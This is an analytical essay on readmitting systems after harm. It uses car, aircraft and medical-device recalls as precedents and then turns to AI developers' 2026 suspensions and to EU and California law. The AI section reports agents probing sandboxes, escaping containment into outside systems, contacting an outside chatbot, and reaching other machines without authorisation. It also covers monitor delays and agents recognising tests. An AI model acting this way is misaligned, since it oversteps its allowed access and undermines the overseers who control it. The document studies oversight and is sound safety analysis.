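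The agent should also return to an earlier stage, even without a failure, after a new model version, a new tool, a loss of monitoring or a large change in the service profile. In each case, the old record no longer describes the agent's present conditions.

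## Recall and readmission of vehicles, aircraft and medical devices

Regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices have decades of experience deciding when a system that has hurt people may go back into use. They use statistics mainly to judge whether a hazard is serious enough to act on. They usually allow the system to return because engineers have found and removed the cause, and hardly ever because it has completed a certain number of runs without incident.

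### The US safety-defect standard

US law requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 sets no number for "unreasonable". A federal appeals court supplied part of the test in 1975, in a case about General Motors truck wheels that broke under heavy loads. It held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal use, including foreseeable misuse. What counts as significant depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and the part's importance to safety, so a failure rate that is harmless in a radio can make a steering column defective. The government can establish a defect from the part's performance record alone, without showing why the part fails.

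The manufacturer usually decides whether a vehicle has a defect. If it finds one, it has five working days to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can also investigate and order a recall itself. NHTSA does not approve the remedy in advance. A recall does not have to take any vehicles off the road, and a company that controls its cars' software may install the fix before it files the report.

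States grant permission to run cars without a driver. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk before it issues a permit, according to the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2026). The DMV can also suspend or restrict that permit, so it has more direct power than NHTSA over a return to service.

### Cruise's two collisions

In March 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco after its software mispredicted the bus's movement. Cruise updated the whole fleet within two days. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, the company reported no other collisions from this problem and concluded that the scenario would not recur.

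By then, Cruise's cars had driven just over 1 million miles without a driver. One collision in 1 million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 40 million miles to one per 180,000 miles, so the count alone could not support the company's view that the event was exceptionally rare. Cruise based that view on finding the prediction error and simulating similar situations.

The second collision, on October 2, 2023, was far more serious. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still hit the pedestrian. The car's software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging the pedestrian along. NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians after receiving two crash reports and finding two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.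 On October 24, the California DMV ordered an immediate suspension of the driverless cars, according to Just Auto. The DMV considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

The DMV acted before it had an estimate of how often such a collision would recur. Cruise produced one two days later, after three weeks of reviewing past driving and running simulations. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If all 950 recalled cars drove 100 miles a day, one such collision would occur every three and a half months to three years.

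Cruise's estimate implies one to ten collisions per 100 million miles, while the human baseline from Kalra and Paddock is 77 reported injuries over the same distance. A rule that compared only total injury rates might have kept the cars in service. But the estimate covers a single fault, and other faults would add to it. This fault also had an obvious correction, since the car should have stayed where it was, and it is hard to call a risk reasonable when the company can remove it with a software update.

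Cruise tested its update against the incident and reported that an updated car would have remained stationary. It installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before resuming driverless service, but that service never resumed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) dates the restart of supervised operations to May 14, 2024, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. A background paper by the California State Assembly records that Cruise lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. The company had a technical fix within a month, but the fix could not resolve the DMV's complaint about misrepresentation.

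### Waymo and stopped school buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo robotaxi passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, citing media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency thought similar incidents were highly likely, according to CBT News' *Waymo faces NHTSA probe after passing stopped school bus*. That was a reasonable inference from a single case, because the same software drove about 2,000 cars. The school district in Austin, Texas, soon documented 19 violations.

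Waymo's engineers were already investigating a rise in such events and traced it to a software release dated August 20. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Waymo designs its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. As a result of the change, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on.

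Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. On December 2 its safety board reviewed the problem, along with data on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to recall the software on 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling to and from school, and the Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the company refused.

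In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer cites a rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians 12 times lower than that of human drivers. This overall rate can be excellent even if the failure rate near stopped school buses is unacceptable. Waymo evidently accepted this, since it recalled the software even though the illegal passing had caused no collisions.

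The violations continued after the update. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district said that five of the 19 occurred after November 5, when Waymo assured it that updates were in place. Some of these five may have involved cars still waiting for the correction. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, so 14 violations occurred up to November 5 and 10 in the ten weeks after it.

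The Independent quotes a Waymo spokesperson as saying there has been "material improvement" since the update. Austin's figures are not enough to show whether this is true. If the cars met the same number of stopped buses in both periods, 14 violations before the update and 10 after are compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from a 72% fall in the violation rate to a 73% rise. A fair test would divide each count by the number of stopped buses the cars encountered in that period.

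One of the later violations had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's correction could have worked as intended without preventing this violation, because it addressed only one of the ways a car could come to pass a bus.

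On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) relays Waymo's reply that its cars have received no school-bus citation since March. Austin alone had been recording about one violation a week, so months of school without a citation would be hard to explain by luck. If cameras and police are still catching violations as before, the cars have probably improved, though perhaps because of changes made after the recall update.

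### Waymo's return to the freeways

Waymo's freeway service is a closer parallel to the return of a suspended agent, because the company took its cars off freeways, made a repair and sent them back. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered construction zones a different way, by driving between the cones.

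This time Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone or failed to recognise the zone. Waymo changed the software, arranged more remote assistance and began to return to freeways on June 25. The report describes these changes but does not include the number of construction zones the repaired cars had passed safely. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) dates the first public rides to July 29, in Phoenix.

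*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, followed by three on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury. The California DMV restricted Waymo's permit on November 11, calling the driverless freeway service an imminent hazard, and Waymo withdrew from freeways in its other markets too. The company then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. At the end of November it had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways. It had taken a similar approach to flooded roads earlier in the year, when NHTSA recorded tighter weather limits and updated maps as an interim remedy.

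KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo must prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the agency has given no timeline. Testing whether the cars meet this standard requires a numerical threshold for reliability.

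Testers could meet such a number here. Eight incidents in 37 days is one every 4.6 days, so by the rule of three, about 14 clean days of equally heavy freeway driving would show at 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. The test should be longer if several cars tend to enter the same closure together. But reaching the old rate would not be much of an achievement, and deliberately sending cars to many different closures would be more informative. Waymo still tests on freeways with a specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), so it could do this without carrying passengers. If 299 varied closures produced no attempted incursion, the average rate per closure would be below 1%, again at 95% confidence.

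### Suspension under the UK Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to a standard based on failure rates. A vehicle qualifies for authorisation if it can drive itself safely, meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and legally, meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing traffic infractions. The government's safety principles must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

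The Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, including when a vehicle no longer meets this test. A company whose cars kept passing school buses could therefore lose its authorisation for an unacceptable rate of infractions, even if nobody knew the cause. In principle, it could argue for reinstatement by showing that the rate had fallen. The Act leaves officials to decide what rate is acceptable. An authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances a car may drive itself, so the Secretary of State could vary it to exclude motorways but still allow city streets, much as the California DMV did with Waymo.

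### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor had given false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Flight-control software called MCAS relied on that sensor alone and repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to the false readings. In early November, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued an emergency directive telling crews how to recognise and counter this.

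In December the FAA estimated that the fleet would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its life if nobody corrected the design. The estimate assumed that about 4,800 aircraft would fly for about 45 years and that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The FAA concluded that the software had to change but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on it, with the directive to pilots as the interim safeguard.

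The FAA's estimate amounts to one fatal accident in about 14,000 aircraft-years. On March 10, 2019, 132 days after the first crash, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. Even if all 387 aircraft delivered by then had been flying throughout those 132 days, the chance of a second accident at the FAA's rate would have been only about 1%. If 1 crew in 10 had failed to respond correctly, the chance would have been about 10%. That September, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing's certification of the aircraft because its assumptions about pilots' responses had not allowed for the many alarms that go off at once in a real emergency.

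The FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13, after several other countries had done so. By then, satellite data and evidence from the crash site had linked the two accidents. The similarity between them suggested that the same mechanism had caused both, so the agency did not need a revised estimate of the failure rate.

The grounding lasted 20 months. In November 2020 the FAA allowed the aircraft to return on these conditions:

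- New software had to compare the readings of two sensors, activate MCAS only once per event and leave pilots able to overpower it.
- Airlines had to install updated display software and reroute some wiring.
- Pilots had to follow revised procedures and complete new training, including time in a simulator.
- Each aircraft had to pass a sensor test and make a flight without passengers before returning to service.

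The FAA's own certification flights in the summer of 2020 took three days. They could show that the redesigned system behaved as intended, but they provided almost no information about the accident rate. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate was below the FAA's 2018 estimate would have required 42,000 aircraft-years without an accident, or 109 years for the 387 aircraft.

Clearing a system for service because one fault was corrected gives assurance only about that fault. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, a manufacturing error unrelated to MCAS. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and let each return to service after an inspection. Inspecting every aircraft makes sense because bolts may be missing from one and not another, but copies of an AI agent all have the same weights.

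### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses "recall" for both removing a device and correcting it where it is, for instance by repairing it or changing its software. Most recalls are voluntary, though the FDA can order one. The agency classifies each recall by how likely and how severe the harm is.

| Class | Harm from using the device |
|---|---|
| I | a reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
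| II | temporary or medically reversible harm, or only a remote probability of serious harm |
| III | harm is unlikely |

The rules do not define "reasonable" and "remote" numerically. FDA staff consider whether injuries have already occurred, how serious and likely further harm is, and whether some patients, such as children or people having surgery, are at greater risk. A device that endangers one small group can therefore belong in Class I even if its average failure rate is low.

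A manufacturer has to investigate the cause of the problem, correct it, and verify that the correction works without creating a new hazard. Recalls also have a sampling standard for effectiveness checks, in which the manufacturer contacts hospitals and other recipients to confirm that they received the notice and acted on it. The share contacted depends on the hazard and can be 100%, a percentage between 10% and 100%, 10%, 2% or zero. If 100 randomly chosen hospitals have all made the correction, at most about 3% of hospitals have not, at 95% confidence. This shows how widely the repair has been made but not how often repaired devices fail. The FDA closes the recall when the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts and it is reasonable to assume that the products have been removed or corrected.

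A correction based on the wrong cause can meet those standards. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. After the second, the manufacturer could not reproduce the fault but suspected a small switch. It changed the switch and its circuit, then claimed the machine was at least five orders of magnitude safer. Four more overdoses followed. In an investigation published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner traced later accidents to software errors. The final correction plan included software changes and hardware safeguards that could stop the beam whatever the software did.

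### Causes and counts

The table lists four estimated failure rates and, for each, how much failure-free service would have been needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the repaired system failed less often.

| Failure | Estimated rate | Clean service needed | Actual or planned basis for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, bus collision | 1 in 1 million miles | 3 million miles | corrected prediction software |
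| Cruise, dragging after a collision | 1 in 10–100 million miles | 30–300 million miles | an update that keeps the car stationary |
| 737 MAX | 1 in 14,000 aircraft-years | 42,000 aircraft-years | redesign, training and a check of each aircraft |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026 | 1 in 4.6 days of fleet driving | 14 days | proof of effective correction |

In the middle two cases, counting clean service was not feasible, as is usual for rare and severe harm. When the mechanism behind the harm is known, a handful of tests can show whether the system still does the specific thing that causes it, so there is no need to measure how often the harm occurs. For failures as frequent as Waymo's, a count is practical, and it would also catch failures whose causes the engineers had missed.

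A known mechanism also makes it possible to act on a single event. Cruise and the FAA both estimated recurrence by combining how often a dangerous situation arises with how often the response to it goes wrong. These correspond to the frequency and the context failure rate in the formula for an agent's overall failure rate. The weak point in the 737 MAX estimate was the rate of wrong responses, which rested on an assumption about pilots. For an agent, that rate can at least be measured by replay.

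### When the cause stays unknown

A learned system can be taken out of service even when the cause of its failures is unknown. Under the 1975 ruling, a performance record alone can establish a defect, and the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits before the company had finished its analysis. There is little reason to require more understanding before suspending an AI agent that nobody can fully explain.

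The process for returning a product to service is harder to apply to stochastic agents. Boeing's engineers could read the MCAS code, list the conditions under which it activated and change them. Waymo's software relies heavily on learned models, but it is divided into parts with recognisable functions, such as predicting what a bus will do, so its engineers could still find plausible causes. Those causes were probably real, but the same harm recurred in other ways, through a remote assistant's mistake near a school bus and through gaps between cones after the company had dealt with missed closure signs. An agent that runs on a single large model has even fewer separate parts for engineers to examine.

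For a learned system, correcting one cause supports only the claim that the harm will not recur by that route. Any wider claim needs the same varied tests or outside barrier that a retrained agent should have when the cause of the harm is unknown. Keeping cars off freeways is such a barrier, like the Therac-25's hardware safeguards, and Waymo could impose it before it had a remedy.

The FDA already accepts measured performance in place of a full explanation when it regulates changes to medical devices that use machine learning. A manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan that specifies future changes, the tests for each change and the results that count as a pass. These plans cover routine updates, not readmission after harm, but setting the pass mark before testing is also useful for readmission because nobody can lower it after seeing the results.

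Regulators also differ in when they check a repair. The FAA reviewed the 737 MAX before allowing it to carry passengers again. NHTSA opened its inquiry into the school-bus correction almost a year after Waymo had installed it, and most of the incidents happened during that time. Checking later gets a sound repair into use sooner, which helps when the old version is dangerous and still in service. Checking later loses that advantage when the system is already suspended. The case for an independent check before the system returns is stronger when the cause of the failure is unknown.

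## How AI developers and AI law handle suspension and resumption

The US aviation regulator decided when the Boeing 737 MAX could carry passengers again. But when OpenAI and Anthropic halted work on their own AI systems several times in 2026, the companies themselves set the conditions for restarting. Only one of these halts involved an agent that was already doing useful work, and the others involved tests or training.

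| What stopped | Kind of activity | Stated basis for resuming | Failure rate required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running agent | deployed agent, limited staff use | better safeguards, checked by replay | none given |
| OpenAI's research jobs after the Hugging Face intrusion | tests and training | each job meets new security rules | none given |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, two weeks | training | hardened environments, wider monitoring | none given |
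| OpenAI's most capable models, September 20 to October 1 | training, tests and tool use | validated fixes, more adversarial testing | none reported |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, from July 23 | test programme | stronger isolation, live monitoring | none given |

### The agent OpenAI returned to service

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on one problem for very long periods, which OpenAI gave to staff for limited, monitored use. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one evaluation, a user told it to post its results only on Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on a public website, as the benchmark's instructions asked. Tests before deployment had not revealed this tendency, and OpenAI paused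 access.

OpenAI then trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can pause it, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. To check the safeguards, researchers replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity. The company restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

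Replay followed by a limited return is a sensible procedure, but OpenAI published no counts. If the replays produced 20 serious actions and the safeguards caught them all, up to 14% of such actions could still get through, at 95% confidence. "Several weeks" without a serious circumvention could mean 500 runs or 50,000, which would put the upper limit on the rate per run at 0.6% or 0.006%, respectively. OpenAI also notes that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. If the model doesn't misbehave in a replay, that replay doesn't test the monitor.

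The result also depends on what OpenAI considered minor. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. In another, it connected without a good reason to other machines belonging to its user and tried to reach colleagues' machines. An operator who counts unauthorised access as a failure would have counted the second case as one. In the first case, the timeout prevented the damage, but that is little evidence of what the agent would do next time. OpenAI does not say whether it defined low severity before or after the replays.

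### OpenAI's two pauses in training

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then reviewed its research jobs one by one. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed changes first. One aim was to ensure that compromising a single job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet.

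OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it hardened and red-teamed the training environments. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before proceeding, but it did not specify what results would be enough.

OpenAI separately restricted Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities and had paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the "critical" threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected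 systems without step-by-step human guidance. Because this threshold measures what a model can do, a model that almost never misbehaves could still exceed it. A developer can use the threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to determine whether a harmful tendency has gone.

The second pause followed another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20 a research model found a gap in network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had validated its fixes and finished more adversarial testing. The article gives no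 pass mark for either condition. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Showing that the repaired boundaries hold would require a new search for weaknesses after the fixes.

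OpenAI also built a central system that can stop any of its research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also ends if the control system itself fails. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take three or four more actions in that time, compared with about 900 in two and a half hours. The 35 seconds don't include the time a person or automatic rule takes to decide to stop the job. Under the August procedures, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing a concern. If the alert was top-priority, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was false before they had to pause the activity. The same agent could take about 360 actions in that hour. The delay should be much shorter if a model in training reaches the internet, because the job stops automatically when monitors detect this,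 according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

### Models that did not come back

OpenAI will not resume training the model that escaped in September and planned a fresh run with more work on alignment. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but the quoted statement gives no numerical threshold. Astra had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

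OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026). The release resembles a return after repair if GPT-6.2 is a further-trained GPT-6.1, but if it is a separate model, OpenAI replaced the one that fell short. Either way, test results from GPT-6.1 cannot establish the failure rate of GPT-6.2, for the same reason that a suspended agent's clean record does not carry over after retraining.

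Replacing a model is reasonable when it is still in development and has no customers. A company whose agent already runs its refunds or backups has more to lose by starting again, and may not have a better model.

### Safety cases and staged review

OpenAI wants to base such decisions on safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a suspended agent, the main claim might be that it will delete a production database in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. Supporting claims might be that the incident's context no longer triggers the deletion, that the repair has not made the agent behave worse in other contexts, and that a monitor stops most of the remaining deletion attempts. Each supporting claim needs its own evidence so that a reviewer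 can see which claim is weakest.

A safety case makes the reasoning easier to examine, but it doesn't determine how strong the evidence must be. One developer could call an agent acceptably safe after 30,000 clean runs, and another after 300.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now. It doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability adds its own complexity.

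The November document divides a model's development and use into three stages: research, staff use and public release. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. Containment is the main safeguard in research. Staff use adds alignment tests and close monitoring, and public release adds protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment. The same stages could guide a return to service. An agent that did harm in public use could go back to supervised staff use, where people could gather evidence from its real work with less at stake.

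### Anthropic's evaluation halt

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity transcripts on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, as soon as it found runs in which a model might have reached the internet and before confirming any incident. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, but kept its released models in service.

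By August 31 the evaluations were running again at Anthropic and its partners. The company had moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and built the monitor that blocks an escape attempt and ends the task. Some high-risk training environments still needed a manual review or a newer monitor.

The alignment investigation was still under way when testing restarted, and nine days later the company withdrew its first explanation of why the models had attacked. The restart did not depend on that explanation because it was justified mainly by containment. Restarting before the investigation ended is defensible for a test programme, where the models are expected to be dangerous enough to be worth testing. It would not be defensible to return one of those models to customers on the same basis, with the same access to real systems.

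Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to several conditions:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester verifies the isolation before every evaluation.
- Before an evaluation starts, the model itself tries to escape under close supervision, without internet access.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are off limits, as instructions and not as claims about the environment.
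- A live monitor ends any run that goes out of bounds.

The third and fourth conditions address two features of the incidents that made harm more likely, an unreachable target and a false statement that there was no internet access. The second condition is less precise. Anthropic says escape testing should ideally be lengthy, since an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, but sets no minimum. If a model failed to escape in 299 attempts, its chance of escaping could still be 1% per attempt. At that rate, a 3,000-run evaluation in which the model tried just as hard could produce about 30 escapes.

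Anthropic also arranged for METR to review the incidents independently, and said in July that METR would have access to all the transcripts and be able to sample from the relevant models. A reviewer with both can check the company's counts and run new replays, including ones the company did not think of or preferred not to try. The arrangement helped even before the review, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering material for METR.

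### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think such a system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 26, businesses that use a high-risk system must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow its instructions. National authorities can also order a correction, withdrawal or recall.

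Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful for a stochastic agent because investigators need the unrepaired version for replays and to check that their tests can detect the fault.

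Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Retraining after an incident could easily qualify. The incident itself does not trigger an assessment, so a provider that tries to repair the agent may need a new one, while a provider that dismisses the failure as bad luck and returns the same agent to service does not need one under this rule, although the authorities can still intervene.

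Article 9 is the closest the EU AI Act comes to a statistical standard. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider must set the threshold before testing, but the Act doesn't specify what it should be, how much confidence the test should give, or whether a system that has already done harm should meet a stricter threshold. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself.

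An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can ask such a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These rules do not define the evidence needed for a return to service either.

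### California's frontier AI law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury or death, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent destroying one company's customer records would usually not count as a critical safety incident.

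California's SB 53 does not require a developer to suspend a model after an incident, or to produce particular evidence before restarting it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management and has the state check their claims about it. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and face penalties if they do not follow it. A tolerable failure rate could therefore become enforceable, but only if the developer chose to include one in its framework.

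OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. Under it, OpenAI determines the root cause, scope and impact of an incident, then works on longer-term solutions. The incident-response section does not specify a failure rate at which a model may return to service. Whether a model has reached a capability threshold depends partly on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

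OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This requirement could be useful for suspensions. If a developer listed "two failures in the same context" as one of these conditions before release, it would have a suspension rule that nobody could relax after the second failure.

### Fixed numbers or judgement

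Choosing the number in advance stops reviewers from adjusting the standard to fit the result. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test for a 1% limit. If reviewers afterwards excuse half of the failures as minor or unrealistic, that chance rises to 22%, even if they believe each excuse.

Human reviewers at Anthropic had discretion to dismiss flags from its automated monitors, and they sometimes dismissed correct flags on flawed training environments as false positives. Those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

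Fixed criteria also let outsiders compare decisions. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether another developer would have released it. If OpenAI and another developer published failure counts for the same harm in the same kinds of context, using the same definition of a run, customers could at least see which agent had failed more often.

The objection to numerical limits is that they can look more certain than they are. If the agent recognizes that it is being tested, the true limit can be far above the stated one. A developer can also meet the stated limit without achieving its purpose. If half of the 299 test situations leave out whatever triggered the harm, the test supports a limit of only about 2% for situations where the trigger is present. Training the agent on situations like those in the test can produce a perfect score while fixing the problem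 only in similar situations.

A limit on the failure rate also covers only the kinds of harm that someone thought to test for. OpenAI's experience with its long-running agent supports this objection. The agent misbehaved in a way that existing tests had missed, so even the strictest limit on failures in those tests would not have kept it out of service.

These objections are good reasons not to rely on a number alone, but weak reasons for having none. Vague standards are just as vulnerable to test recognition and narrow patches, and this is harder to see when no one has written down what the tests were supposed to show. A workable rule would let reviewers refuse an agent that has met the numerical standard, but never admit one that has missed it. Reviewers who can only add refusals cannot raise the chance that a dangerous agent passes. They will keep out some safe agents, so they should have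 to give reasons, and the operator should be able to respond with a new test registered in advance.

### Who should decide

Developers know their systems best and can act fastest. Anthropic stopped its evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts, while the EU normally allows 15 days just for reporting. Whoever notices the problem first should therefore keep the power to suspend, and should need little evidence to use it, because a mistaken suspension is usually easy to reverse.

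Returning an agent to service is different because the developer pays for every extra week of testing. OpenAI acknowledges that its new security requirements caused great cost and delay to its research. Under that pressure, even an honest company may prefer the more favourable reading of an ambiguous result.

Outside evaluators can correct for this if they have enough access and independence. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. But few organisations are qualified to do this work, and METR also agreed to review Anthropic's incidents, so a blind spot at one evaluator could affect decisions at several developers. Evaluators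 can also make mistakes, as AISI's July incident showed.

Governments can issue a binding refusal to return an AI agent to service, but most have not taken on this role. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute offers to help build technical standards and says it is not seeking to impose requirements. A regulator would also struggle to keep up if it had to approve an agent's return after every minor error, such as a wrong refund.

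The work can be divided by what each party does well. The developer should make the repair, and an evaluator should keep the test situations secret and count the failures. If failures would harm the public, a regulator should set the tolerable failure rate, because the people at risk have no say in a developer's internal review. If only the operator stands to lose, as with an agent that manages the operator's own files, the operator alone can reasonably choose the rate and decide whether to return the agent to service.
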